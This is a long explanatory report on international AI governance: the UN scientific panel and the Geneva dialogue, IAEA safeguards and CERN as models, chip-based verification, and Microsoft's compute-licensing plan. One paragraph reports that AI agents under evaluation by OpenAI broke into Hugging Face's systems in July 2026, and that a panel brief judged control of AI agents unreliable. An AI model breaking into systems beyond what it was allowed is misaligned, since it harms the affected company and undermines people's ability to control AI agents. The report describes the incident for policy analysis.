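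The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, including ones that arise after their appointment. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution excludes military AI.

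Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding its administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is much closer to IPAIS than to the IPCC, because no assembly of governments approves its findings. But governments left it without detailed rules for writing reports or settling disagreements. When the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on such rules and publish them.

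The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and, according to the Inquirer, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only publish reports, so it has no authority over AI. Suleyman and Schmidt had expected that a panel without policy powers could avoid such disputes, but this one did not.

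Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had a management role at a large state-owned bank. The Council on Foreign Relations raised a similar concern about companies, because four of the 40 members had their main jobs at large American technology firms. The disclosure rule makes such ties visible but does not exclude anyone. Excluding everyone from industry would also have a drawback, because few people outside the companies have worked on the most advanced models.

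The nationality limit also affects expertise. By the panel's count, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, but each country has only two citizens on the panel. The limit makes the panel more credible in countries that use AI without building it. It also means most members have to learn about the leading models from outside.

### The UN panel's first reports

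The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. It published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

The members also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. This is a problem for any panel that reviews existing research, including theirs. They recommended more independent testing and continued monitoring of AI systems after release, which would produce evidence sooner.

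The report covers much more than IPAIS would have, including jobs, education, languages, human rights and the safety of children. The evidence on some of these subjects conflicts. For example, the panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Danish data. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

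Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the UN panel's definition of AI. He argued that the panel had adapted earlier definitions in a way that left out the people who design and train AI systems, and that policies based on its report might overlook them too. This is a little harsh, because the panel also wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledged. But it is a fair warning that scientists can make political choices even when diplomats are not involved.

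The panel produced its first brief more quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment on September 21. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the assessment, which found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

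Two months is fast for an international scientific body, and the brief is the sort of early warning Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. The panel released it unedited, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for speed, as long as the panel corrects its mistakes and readers do not treat a brief as equal to a full assessment.

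The panel falls well short of the IPAIS design in funding and access to information. It has to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which for the first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It cannot require companies to share unpublished test results, and neither can the International AI Safety Report. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a body that companies would trust and report to, and neither has become one. The UN panel wrote in its report that without independent assessment, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on "developer goodwill."

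### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries.

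The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of converging views. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. These areas are very general, and countries agreed less on human rights than the list suggests. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, as EJIL: Talk! points out, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not. Access to AI technology was the theme most countries shared.

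Few of the statements dealt with how to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security, the kind of danger IPAIS would have concentrated on. This is understandable, because a country with no advanced AI developers can do little about the safety of the leading models, but it can ask for computers and training.

The Geneva meeting also shows how the UN panel's position differs from the IPCC's. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later and have used the IPCC's assessments in their negotiations ever since. The AI dialogue does not negotiate treaties, so it is not obvious how even a clear finding by the panel would lead to international rules. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will at least try to get governments to agree on priorities. The General Assembly can then reconsider the terms of both the panel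 and the dialogue in the session that begins that September, more than a year before the first panel members' appointments end.

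## May 2024: what Microsoft's commissioned studies say of the IAEA and CERN

A scientific panel can warn governments about an AI model, but it cannot inspect datacenters or build them. The IAEA sends inspectors into member countries, and CERN builds machines that no single member could afford. In October 2023, Microsoft invited people who had studied such institutions or worked in them to a one-day workshop at its campus in Redmond, Washington. It then asked them to write chapters for *Global Governance*, which it published in May 2024 with a chapter on its own position. An updated edition followed in September.

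Trevor Findlay of the University of Melbourne, who once served on a UN advisory board on disarmament, wrote about the IAEA. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a physicist, wrote about CERN, which he once led as director general. The lessons they drew for AI are their own rather than Microsoft's.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA began with President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 that advanced nuclear countries give some of their nuclear material to an agency, which would pass it on for use in medicine, farming and power stations. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the idea in secret, and the agency opened in Vienna in 1957. But both superpowers soon supplied other countries directly, so the agency never became a clearinghouse. Its main job became checking that countries did not divert civilian material to weapons.

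The agency calls this system safeguards. By Findlay's account, it works roughly like this:

1. **Declaration:** A country tells the agency what nuclear material it has, how much and where. Enriched uranium and plutonium matter most, because both can go into a bomb.
2. **Accounting:** The agency follows the declared material through each facility and checks that the quantities add up.
3. **Inspection:** About 200 inspectors visit the sites, and laboratories analyze the samples they take.
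4. **Surveillance between visits:** Seals show whether anyone has tampered with the material, and cameras watch it remotely. Analysts study satellite images, public information and, in extreme cases, intelligence from member states.
5. **Finding:** The agency's board of 35 governments can declare, by a simple majority, that a country has violated its obligations.
6. **Referral:** The board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose economic sanctions and ultimately authorize military force.

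The board has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

Accounting is useful because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb takes. In safeguards, this amount is called a "significant quantity", which PRCP (2024), a research center in Prague, gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can find only 90, they know enough for a bomb is missing.

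All this is fairly cheap. In September 2023 the agency had 178 member states, about 2,560 staff and a regular budget of about $420 million for 2022–23. That budget has not grown in real terms since 1985, and the United States pays up to a quarter of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) reports that, with this money and voluntary contributions, the agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and maintains over 23,000 seals. The regular budget would pay for the computing in about two training runs like the $200 million one in the earlier example.

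The agency's work on preventing accidents and nuclear terrorism is much less strict than its safeguards. Countries promise to do their best, report voluntarily and receive visiting experts who make recommendations. Even after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, governments did not add compulsory inspections. Findlay thinks the visits have improved countries' performance, but that voluntary standards tend to fall to the level the least willing country will accept. People who want "an IAEA for AI" usually mean the safeguards, though the safety work would be much easier to copy.

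### An unequal bargain

Safeguards were voluntary until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force from 1970, made them compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) only have to consider voluntary agreements.

In return for accepting inspections, countries get the IAEA's help with planning their energy supply and using nuclear technology, and everyone gains some assurance that their neighbors are not building a bomb. Findlay thinks a bargain of this kind between rich and poor countries can decide whether a new international system succeeds.

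Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* describes a forecast by the American defense secretary Robert McNamara that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, none of which ever built one. The prospect alarmed Washington and Moscow enough that they worked together to stop the spread, even in the middle of the Cold War.

Duties also differ among the countries that have no weapons. After inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons program in 1991, the agency wrote an Additional Protocol with more intrusive checks, but countries can decline to sign it, as Saudi Arabia has. In November 2026, the agency's director general called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory" although they leave out the protocol, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’*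 (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, yet they can sit on the agency's board and judge countries that did.

If governments copied these terms for AI, the United States and China would have the status of the nuclear powers. Inspectors would have compulsory access almost everywhere except in the two countries that produce most of the leading models. The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed in May 2023 would have to inspect those two countries, but the IAEA has no power to require inspections in the nuclear powers.

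Referral to the Security Council would fail for the same reason. No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, but the United States and China each have one in the Council and could block sanctions against themselves. An AI agency would need another penalty, such as the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed, and even those would work poorly against the two largest economies.

### Findlay's lessons for AI

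Findlay wants companies involved from the beginning. Governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, so the IAEA dealt with diplomats and kept companies at a distance. He regards this as a flaw that the agency has only recently begun to correct. In AI, a few companies have most of the expertise. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organizations can respond. Findlay suggests looking at the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented along with governments.

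His own history describes how private uranium miners lobbied countries with large deposits, such as Australia and Canada, to keep natural uranium out of safeguards. AI companies with a vote would have similar reasons to seek exemptions for their own products. An agency would get most of what it needs from them by giving them a seat without a vote and requiring them to report test results.

Findlay bases his advice to avoid vetoes on the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Its negotiators listed the countries that had to ratify it before it could take effect, including India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran and North Korea. Each could therefore block it, and the organization meant to enforce the ban still cannot inspect the site of a suspected test. Findlay concludes that an AI agreement should start with most of the important countries rather than wait for all of them.

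This is good advice for a treaty with many important members, but an AI treaty would have only two, the United States and China. If either stayed out, the other would see little reason to limit its own developers, so each would have a veto in practice, whatever the treaty's terms. A narrower agreement could still cover measures that each country wants regardless of what the other does, such as protecting model weights from terrorists.

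Findlay also warns against dividing countries permanently into "haves" and "have nots". The NPT's division has caused resentment for decades, and equal duties would be fairer. But the superpowers supported the NPT partly because it let them keep their weapons while other countries went without. An AI treaty with equal duties would require a sacrifice from the United States and China that the NPT did not require of the superpowers.

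He thinks AI may prove harder to govern than nuclear material. Somebody who wants a bomb has to mine, process, enrich and shape the uranium, and even governments find it hard to obtain weapons-grade material. By contrast, he expects that any citizen of any country could misuse AI.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any has been stolen from a store. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file in place, so an inspector who found every file on a developer's list still wouldn't know whether there were copies elsewhere.

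Chips are a better candidate for counting. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared the resources that go into AI and found that computing power suits accounting best, because the most advanced chips are used for little except large-scale AI and fill large buildings, while data and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips also depend on few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

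Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using this supply chain for enforcement. An international agency would write safeguards and check compliance, while a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid its members to export large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed the checks. The agreement would copy the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with safeguards, and would bypass the Security Council. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that it is hard to protect shared export controls against a member that later breaks them.

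To monitor AI chips the way they monitor uranium, inspectors would first have to know where the existing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the best public figures in *How to Catch a GPU*. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million chips (5% of the total), enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 each.

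Finding a hidden cluster depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measured clusters in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Chips in the cluster | Power needed | What someone could see from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant much too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

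In one test with satellite images, a program recognized every datacenter above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but the table suggests that they would have to rely more on informers and sales records as clusters shrink.

Better algorithms make this much worse. At the sixfold yearly gain used earlier, in two years about 280 chips could do the work that takes 10,000 today. A satellite can find the larger cluster, but the smaller one would look like part of an ordinary office building. The significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink in this way. PRCP's brief therefore calls the equivalent quantity of compute a moving target.

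Some proposals would already require inspectors to find clusters too small to detect from outside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of thresholds. A country could hide a hundred H100s in a shipping container.

Tracking new chips is more promising. If factories reported every chip they made and inspectors followed each one to a registered datacenter, only chips made before the agreement could stay hidden. Their number would shrink as they failed or became too slow to be useful. This is a good reason to start a register early, even if governments have not agreed on what else to do with it.

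### Checking what a chip computes

Inspectors would have to do more than count chips. If all the plutonium is in storage, nobody is making a bomb with it, but a registered chip in a locked building could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and it looks the same either way. Inspectors would have to find out what the chip was doing without learning trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check:

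- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what they run.
- Devices on the cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the owner declared.
- Sensors could measure electricity use, while a separate computer that both sides trust reran parts of the declared work.
- Employees could report violations through protected channels.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for contradictions.
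- Intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence.

The sensors would allow accounting quite close to the nuclear kind. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, declares a training run of 7.8 × 10^24 operations, but its electricity use suggests about 9 × 10^24. The difference of 1.2 × 10^24 operations is more than the 10^24 threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested for licensing a model, so Alder would have to explain it. The estimate would need to be precise, though, because an error of 15% could hide a difference that large.

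Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually give meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Only the three that depend on people are nearly ready, and their reliability is uncertain in a country that can intimidate its engineers. Governments and companies have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment for the other three.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Other countries may have learned to make advanced chips by then, and developers may be able to spread training over many small sites.

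Ansari does borrow one useful idea from the IAEA. A seal on a nuclear container shows when someone has opened it, even though it can't stop them. Chips could reveal tampering in the same way. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the controls on a few chips, but it could hardly alter thousands by hand without leaving traces for an inspector.

Until the hardware exists, inspectors could check that chips are switched off. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require this whenever its technical body could not tell what the chips were doing. This would be effective because chips cannot train models without power. It would also shut down ordinary commercial services, so governments would probably accept it only if they were very frightened.

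Chips could therefore do much of uranium's job for the largest training runs, for some years, but not for models that already exist.

### Nuclear specialists against the comparison, and the replies

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's founders suggested an agency like the IAEA, Stewart (2023) rejected the idea in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarizes his reasons: AI is intangible, private companies dominate it, and nobody has established how it would destroy the world.

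In *Going Nuclear?*, David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson, researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, answered the nuclear specialists. They point out that computing takes space and energy, that datacenters need physical protection much as nuclear plants do, and that American export controls already treat advanced chips somewhat like nuclear equipment. This is a fair answer about training models, but not about copied weights.

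They also note that the IAEA audits private facilities as well as public ones, so private ownership need not prevent inspections. Speed is a harder difference to deal with, because developers change their models so often that inspectors would have to keep relearning them.

Stewart's point about the path to disaster is the hardest to answer. Nuclear inspectors know what a bomb requires and can work backwards to the material. AI inspectors would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much compute those abilities require, and experts disagree about both. Morse's advice to start with subjects such as biological weapons would help with this problem too.

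Other critics worry about how the nuclear comparison affects the debate. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the discussion of how to regulate it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argued that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector. But governments can write rules for each sector and also have an agency monitor the largest datacenters. Rules on lending and medicine would still be worth having, but they would not stop a country from training a dangerous model in secret.

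Backovsky and Bryson are more interested in how the IAEA is organized than in how it measures uranium. They admire its combination of political authority, technical skill and independence. In 2003, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States, the agency's largest funder. An AI agency would need the same independence from the United States, and probably from a few companies.

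Both sides agree that nuclear governance took a long time. Twelve years passed between Hiroshima and the opening of the IAEA, and Backovsky and Bryson accept that AI cannot wait as long. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Crises did bring later reforms, such as the Additional Protocol after the discovery in Iraq.

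Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, considers coordination on AI close to impossible under present conditions and advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change those conditions. The verification research would be valuable preparation. A frightened government might agree to inspections within weeks, but nobody could design, test and install the sensors that quickly.

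The IAEA is also under strain. *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general warned at the agency's general conference in September 2026 that attacks on nuclear facilities were rising and the guardrails against proliferation were falling. Inspectors can report what a country is doing, but other governments have to act on it.

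### How CERN works

European governments created CERN so that their physicists could have machines too expensive for any one country, and so that people who had recently been at war would work together. It does not inspect or regulate anyone. Twelve countries signed its founding treaty in 1953, and it had 23 members when Llewellyn Smith wrote his chapter in Microsoft's volume. About 3,400 people worked for it, and more than 13,000 physicists from around the world used its facilities near Geneva.

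Each member sends two delegates to the governing Council, usually a government representative and a scientist. The Council appoints the director general, who may not take instructions from any government. Changing the treaty, admitting a member or approving a major project requires unanimity. Most other decisions formally need two-thirds of the votes, but the delegates usually negotiate until they agree.

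CERN's members pay in cash, in proportion to their average national income over the previous three years. If the members' incomes add up to $20 trillion and one country's is $4 trillion, it pays 20%, unless that exceeds a limit that protects the largest contributors. Since 1991, the finance committee's recommendations have also needed the support of countries that together pay a certain share of the budget, now 70%. Countries that together pay more than 30% can therefore block spending.

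CERN tries to spread its contracts among the countries that pay for them. It divides each country's share of the contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% of the budget and receives 6% of the contracts has a ratio of 0.6, and CERN may give that country's companies a chance to match a lower bid from elsewhere.

The treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Scientists at CERN discovered the Higgs boson and invented the World Wide Web.

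### Llewellyn Smith's questions for an AI body

Llewellyn Smith listed questions that the founders of an AI organization would have to answer, rather than proposing a particular institution. He wrote of an organization "charged with governing AI", but some of his advice concerns buying computers, which a research laboratory would need more than a regulator would.

One question is whether to attach the new body to an existing one. A large X-ray laser in Hamburg, for example, was built beside an established German laboratory and could rely on its administration. An AI body could start quickly this way, because it would mainly need staff and computing power. The International AI Safety Report's British secretariat is a similar arrangement, with the drawback that it depends on one government.

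Another question is what role companies should have. Llewellyn Smith suggests making them observers or giving them some kind of associate status. CERN's associate members are countries that can attend and speak at many of the Council's meetings but cannot vote. A similar status would suit AI developers well and meet Findlay's demand to involve industry without letting companies approve their own rules.

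He also suggests a neutral parent body such as UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organization. All the likely members already belong to UNESCO, and it helped set up SESAME, a research center in the Middle East whose members include Iran, Israel and Palestine. If those three can share a laboratory, the United States and China conceivably could, though SESAME's research has much less military value than advanced AI.

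Finally, he prefers cash to contributions of equipment. At ITER, an international fusion project, several countries make parts of the same large components, which has raised costs and caused technical problems. An AI laboratory could avoid this by buying its computers on the open market. But most of the money would then go to a few chip companies and their suppliers. Most members would get hardly any contracts, so their ratio, as CERN calculates it, would be close to zero.

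### A CERN for AI

The comparison with CERN is weakest on money. Particle physicists had no commercial competitors, so governments could build the best machine in the world by pooling their budgets, but AI companies already own the best machines. At the rate of $2 an hour per chip used earlier, renting 100,000 chips for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, more than four times the IAEA's regular budget. Shared among 23 countries, this is an affordable sum of about $76 million each, but it would rent only half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counted. The laboratory would also have to replace its chips every few years, while a particle collider can run for decades.

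Public money can still buy useful computing capacity. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each and likened them to a CERN for AI. Private companies would be partners in the gigafactories and could use them to develop their own models, so they would be more like a shared datacenter than a laboratory whose members own the results.

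Openness is the other difficulty. CERN can publish everything because its findings, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, are of little use for doing harm. If a joint laboratory trained a highly capable model and published the weights, criminals and hostile governments could use them. If it kept the weights secret, it would abandon the openness that made CERN trusted, and it would have to guard them from thousands of visiting researchers. Member governments would also want copies, some for their armed forces.

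A laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid much of this. In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It would study how to test models and prevent accidents, and leave others to compete to build the most capable model. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for such research, especially when competitors can use the results, so the case for public funding is stronger here.

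Ho and colleagues warned that the laboratory might not get enough access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the developers who need them most. Researchers could split their time between the laboratory and a company, as CERN's users keep their jobs at their home universities. Access is harder to secure, because a company can refuse or restrict it whenever the findings become embarrassing. Governments could make access a condition of a license, which would connect the laboratory to Smith's plan for regulating highly capable models.

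Even a safety laboratory could not publish everything. Research on how to make a model refuse dangerous requests can help every developer, but a detailed test of whether the model can design a virus may also help an attacker. The American government already keeps its own test of cyber capabilities classified. The founders would have to replace CERN's simple rule on publication with case-by-case decisions about what to release, and choose who makes them.

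## May 2024: Microsoft's own plan for international AI governance

In the foreword to Microsoft's volume, Smith and Crampton left open which of the institutions studied by their outside contributors was the best model for AI. They wrote that the question should be "less about which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about which functions AI governance needs. Under this approach, governments could borrow ICAO's way of writing standards without its near-universal membership, or the IAEA's technical help without its inspectors.

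In the first chapter, which presents its own position, Microsoft set out three outcomes for countries to aim at:

- **Globally significant risk governance:** Countries work together on the most severe dangers, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons.
- **Regulatory interoperability:** National rules on AI are similar enough that a company can follow several sets of them without repeating the same work.
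- **Inclusive progress:** People around the world can use AI and help to develop it.

Four functions would produce these outcomes, and Microsoft matched each one to bodies that already perform it. Three of the bodies deal with finance: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Basel Committee, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold.

| Function | Bodies that perform it | How they do it | Outcomes it mainly serves |
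|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and manage severe risks | IAEA, FSB | The IAEA checks countries' nuclear declarations, and the FSB looks for threats to the financial system | Risk governance |
| Set common standards and get countries to apply them | ICAO, IAEA, FATF, FSB, Basel Committee | Experts draft standards, and countries adopt them | Risk governance and interoperability |
| Build scientific agreement | IPCC | Volunteer scientists assess published research | All three |
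| Widen access to resources | CERN, IAEA | CERN's members share machines, and the IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology | Inclusive progress and interoperability |

The IAEA appears three times because it took on more kinds of work as it grew. Financial regulators spread the work among several bodies instead, and Microsoft expected AI governance to develop the same way.

However, separating the functions can break the connections between them. A country that accepts IAEA inspections gets help with nuclear technology in return. Microsoft wanted wider access to computing, models and AI skills training, but did not make any of this conditional on accepting safety rules. A country without advanced developers would therefore have had little reason to join the stricter parts of the plan.

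Access was also the part of the plan closest to Microsoft's ordinary business. The company's examples included a skills program that had reached more than 80 million people. It also cited over $17.5 billion of new AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, Japan, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, though these are not the places with the least computing capacity.

### Two models from finance

In 2023, Smith had already taken his KYC rule from banking, and FATF is the body that promotes such rules internationally. The G7 set it up in the 1980s because drug traffickers were laundering money through banks in many countries. Christina Parajon Skinner of the University of Pennsylvania, who wrote the finance chapter in Microsoft's volume, explains that FATF is not based on a treaty. Its nearly 40 members still promise to follow its recommendations and to let each other check that they do.

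In a mutual evaluation, assessors first check whether a country has the right laws. They then visit, and the country has to show evidence that the laws work, so strict rules that nobody enforces are not enough to pass. FATF publishes the report. If the report is bad, banks elsewhere may examine payments from that country more closely or refuse them, which costs honest businesses money and gives them a reason to complain to their government.

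Governments could check each other's supervision of AI compute providers in much the same way. Foreign assessors would check, for example, whether Japan's regulator actually made cloud companies identify their customers, and they would not need to see any model. The market pressure would probably be weaker, because a developer that trains a model in a badly rated country can copy the weights and take them elsewhere, whereas laundered money is of little use to a criminal if foreign banks will not accept it.

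The FSB watches for dangers that existing standards miss. Banks had international capital rules before 2008, but these did not prevent the financial crisis. The G20, a group of large economies, responded by widening the role of a forum founded in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and turning it into the FSB. The board studies new threats to financial stability, publishes warnings and writes roadmaps for shared problems, such as inefficient payments between countries.

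Microsoft hoped that countries sharing information about AI could respond to new dangers as quickly as the FSB's members do, but Skinner writes that it is hard to say what effect the FSB's warnings have had.

She also points out that unelected officials agree on these financial standards, which often end up in national law. The public can rarely find out who sits in the working groups, which makes it easier for outside interests to influence them. A network of AI safety institutes would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because it would rely on AI companies for much of its technical knowledge.

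Informal bodies can also be slow. The Basel Committee adopted its third set of capital rules in 2010, and the United States was still finishing its version when Skinner wrote her chapter.

### The three steps

Microsoft used these models in a plan for the most severe risks, including AI-assisted weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control. It has three steps:

1. **Shared standards:** A network of AI safety institutes agrees on which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards work.
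2. **Notice of training:** Developers tell their home governments about highly capable models before training them. Compute providers report very large uses of compute, and governments share the information.
3. **Licenses for compute providers:** A company needs a license from its home government to provide compute for training or running highly capable models. It has to keep its datacenters secure and check that its customers have met the standards.

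The first step had already begun when Microsoft published the plan. Britain and the United States had set up institutes in late 2023 and agreed in April 2024 to work together on research, standards and testing. Japan, Singapore and Canada were creating their own. Microsoft suggested that the network hold regular meetings, linked to the AI summits that Britain had started, and work with outside experts as ICAO's technical panels do. The institutes would also coordinate on thresholds, basing them on training compute until they had better tests of capability.

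Microsoft wanted the institutes to judge a model with its safeguards switched on. A model capable of explaining how to make a virus could therefore pass if it reliably refused to do so. This is reasonable for a model that people can use only through the developer's service, but it would not be enough for a model with open weights, because users can often remove the safeguards.

Under the third step, a developer would need approval from its home government or from a private assessor accredited by an AI safety institute. Other countries could then accept that approval, which is the mutual recognition Smith had wanted in 2023.

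### Matching the two records

The second step depends on two companies reporting the same training run separately. Suppose Alder, the invented American developer from the earlier examples, rents 100,000 chips for 120 days from Hayama, an invented cloud company in Japan. At 100 trillion operations a second per chip, the run takes about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. Both countries have joined the agreement and set the threshold at 10^26.

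1. Alder notifies the American government and gets proof that it has done so.
2. Hayama asks for the proof before it lets Alder use the chips.
3. Hayama reports the customer and the amount of compute to the Japanese government.
4. Japan passes the report to the United States, which compares it with Alder's notice.

If both companies follow the rules, the records match. The United States doesn't have to send Alder's notice to Japan, so the check reveals little about the model to a foreign government. But the report must include Alder's name, the dates and the amount of compute, which is more than the "high-level information" Microsoft said governments would share.

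The records can also disagree:

| | Hayama reports the run | Hayama reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder gave notice** | Officials compare the dates and amounts | Alder may have postponed the run or trained elsewhere, or Hayama may have broken the rules |
| **Alder gave no notice** | Alder may have hidden the run, or Hayama may have mistaken another large job for training | Neither government learns of the run |

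A report without a notice gives officials reason to question both companies, because it suggests that Hayama either did not insist on seeing the proof or accepted a forged one.

Alder might try to avoid the check by dividing the run equally between Hayama and a second provider. Each would see only about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and neither would have to report. Governments could respond by making providers report anything above 10^25 operations and adding up each customer's totals across providers. Alder would then need at least eleven providers to stay hidden, and coordinating a training run across that many would be difficult. But governments would also receive reports on many more customers who had done nothing wrong.

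Alder could escape more simply by building its own datacenter, because no supplier would then ask it for proof or file a report. Microsoft's chapter does not discuss this case. In 2023, Smith had at least expected such developers to qualify for a datacenter license. The 2024 plan would license companies that provide compute, but it is unclear whether that includes a developer using its own datacenter. The omission is serious because the developers most able to train dangerous models are also the most able to afford a datacenter, and Google and Meta already had their own.

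Alder could also rent from a company based in a country outside the agreement. Alder would still have to notify the American government, but nobody would check that it had. This gap is limited because providers report to their home governments. An American cloud company would presumably have to report a run in its datacenter even in a country that had not joined.

The third step would give governments another chance to catch Alder. If Alder wanted to sell access to the finished model, any licensed provider hosting it would have to ask to see Alder's safety approval. This would stop most commercial developers without approval, but not one that kept the model for itself or published the weights.

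### What changed after May 2023

In 2023, Smith wanted an American agency to license models and datacenters, and suggested international agencies modeled on ICAO. A year later, Microsoft's plan did not include a world agency for AI. Each government would supervise its own companies, which Microsoft thought would ease fears that foreign inspectors might leak sensitive information.

The plan also used the word "license" only for compute providers. Developers would need approval instead, but the difference is small in practice. If every licensed datacenter has to turn away unapproved developers, a developer that relies on those datacenters needs approval to train or sell a highly capable model.

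The change makes cloud companies responsible for more of the enforcement. They are well placed for this because they can refuse service before a training run starts, while a regulator may hear about the run only afterwards. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop their own models. They would learn when competitors were planning large training runs, and could delay a rival by being slow to accept its documents. A government adopting the plan would have to restrict how providers used this information.

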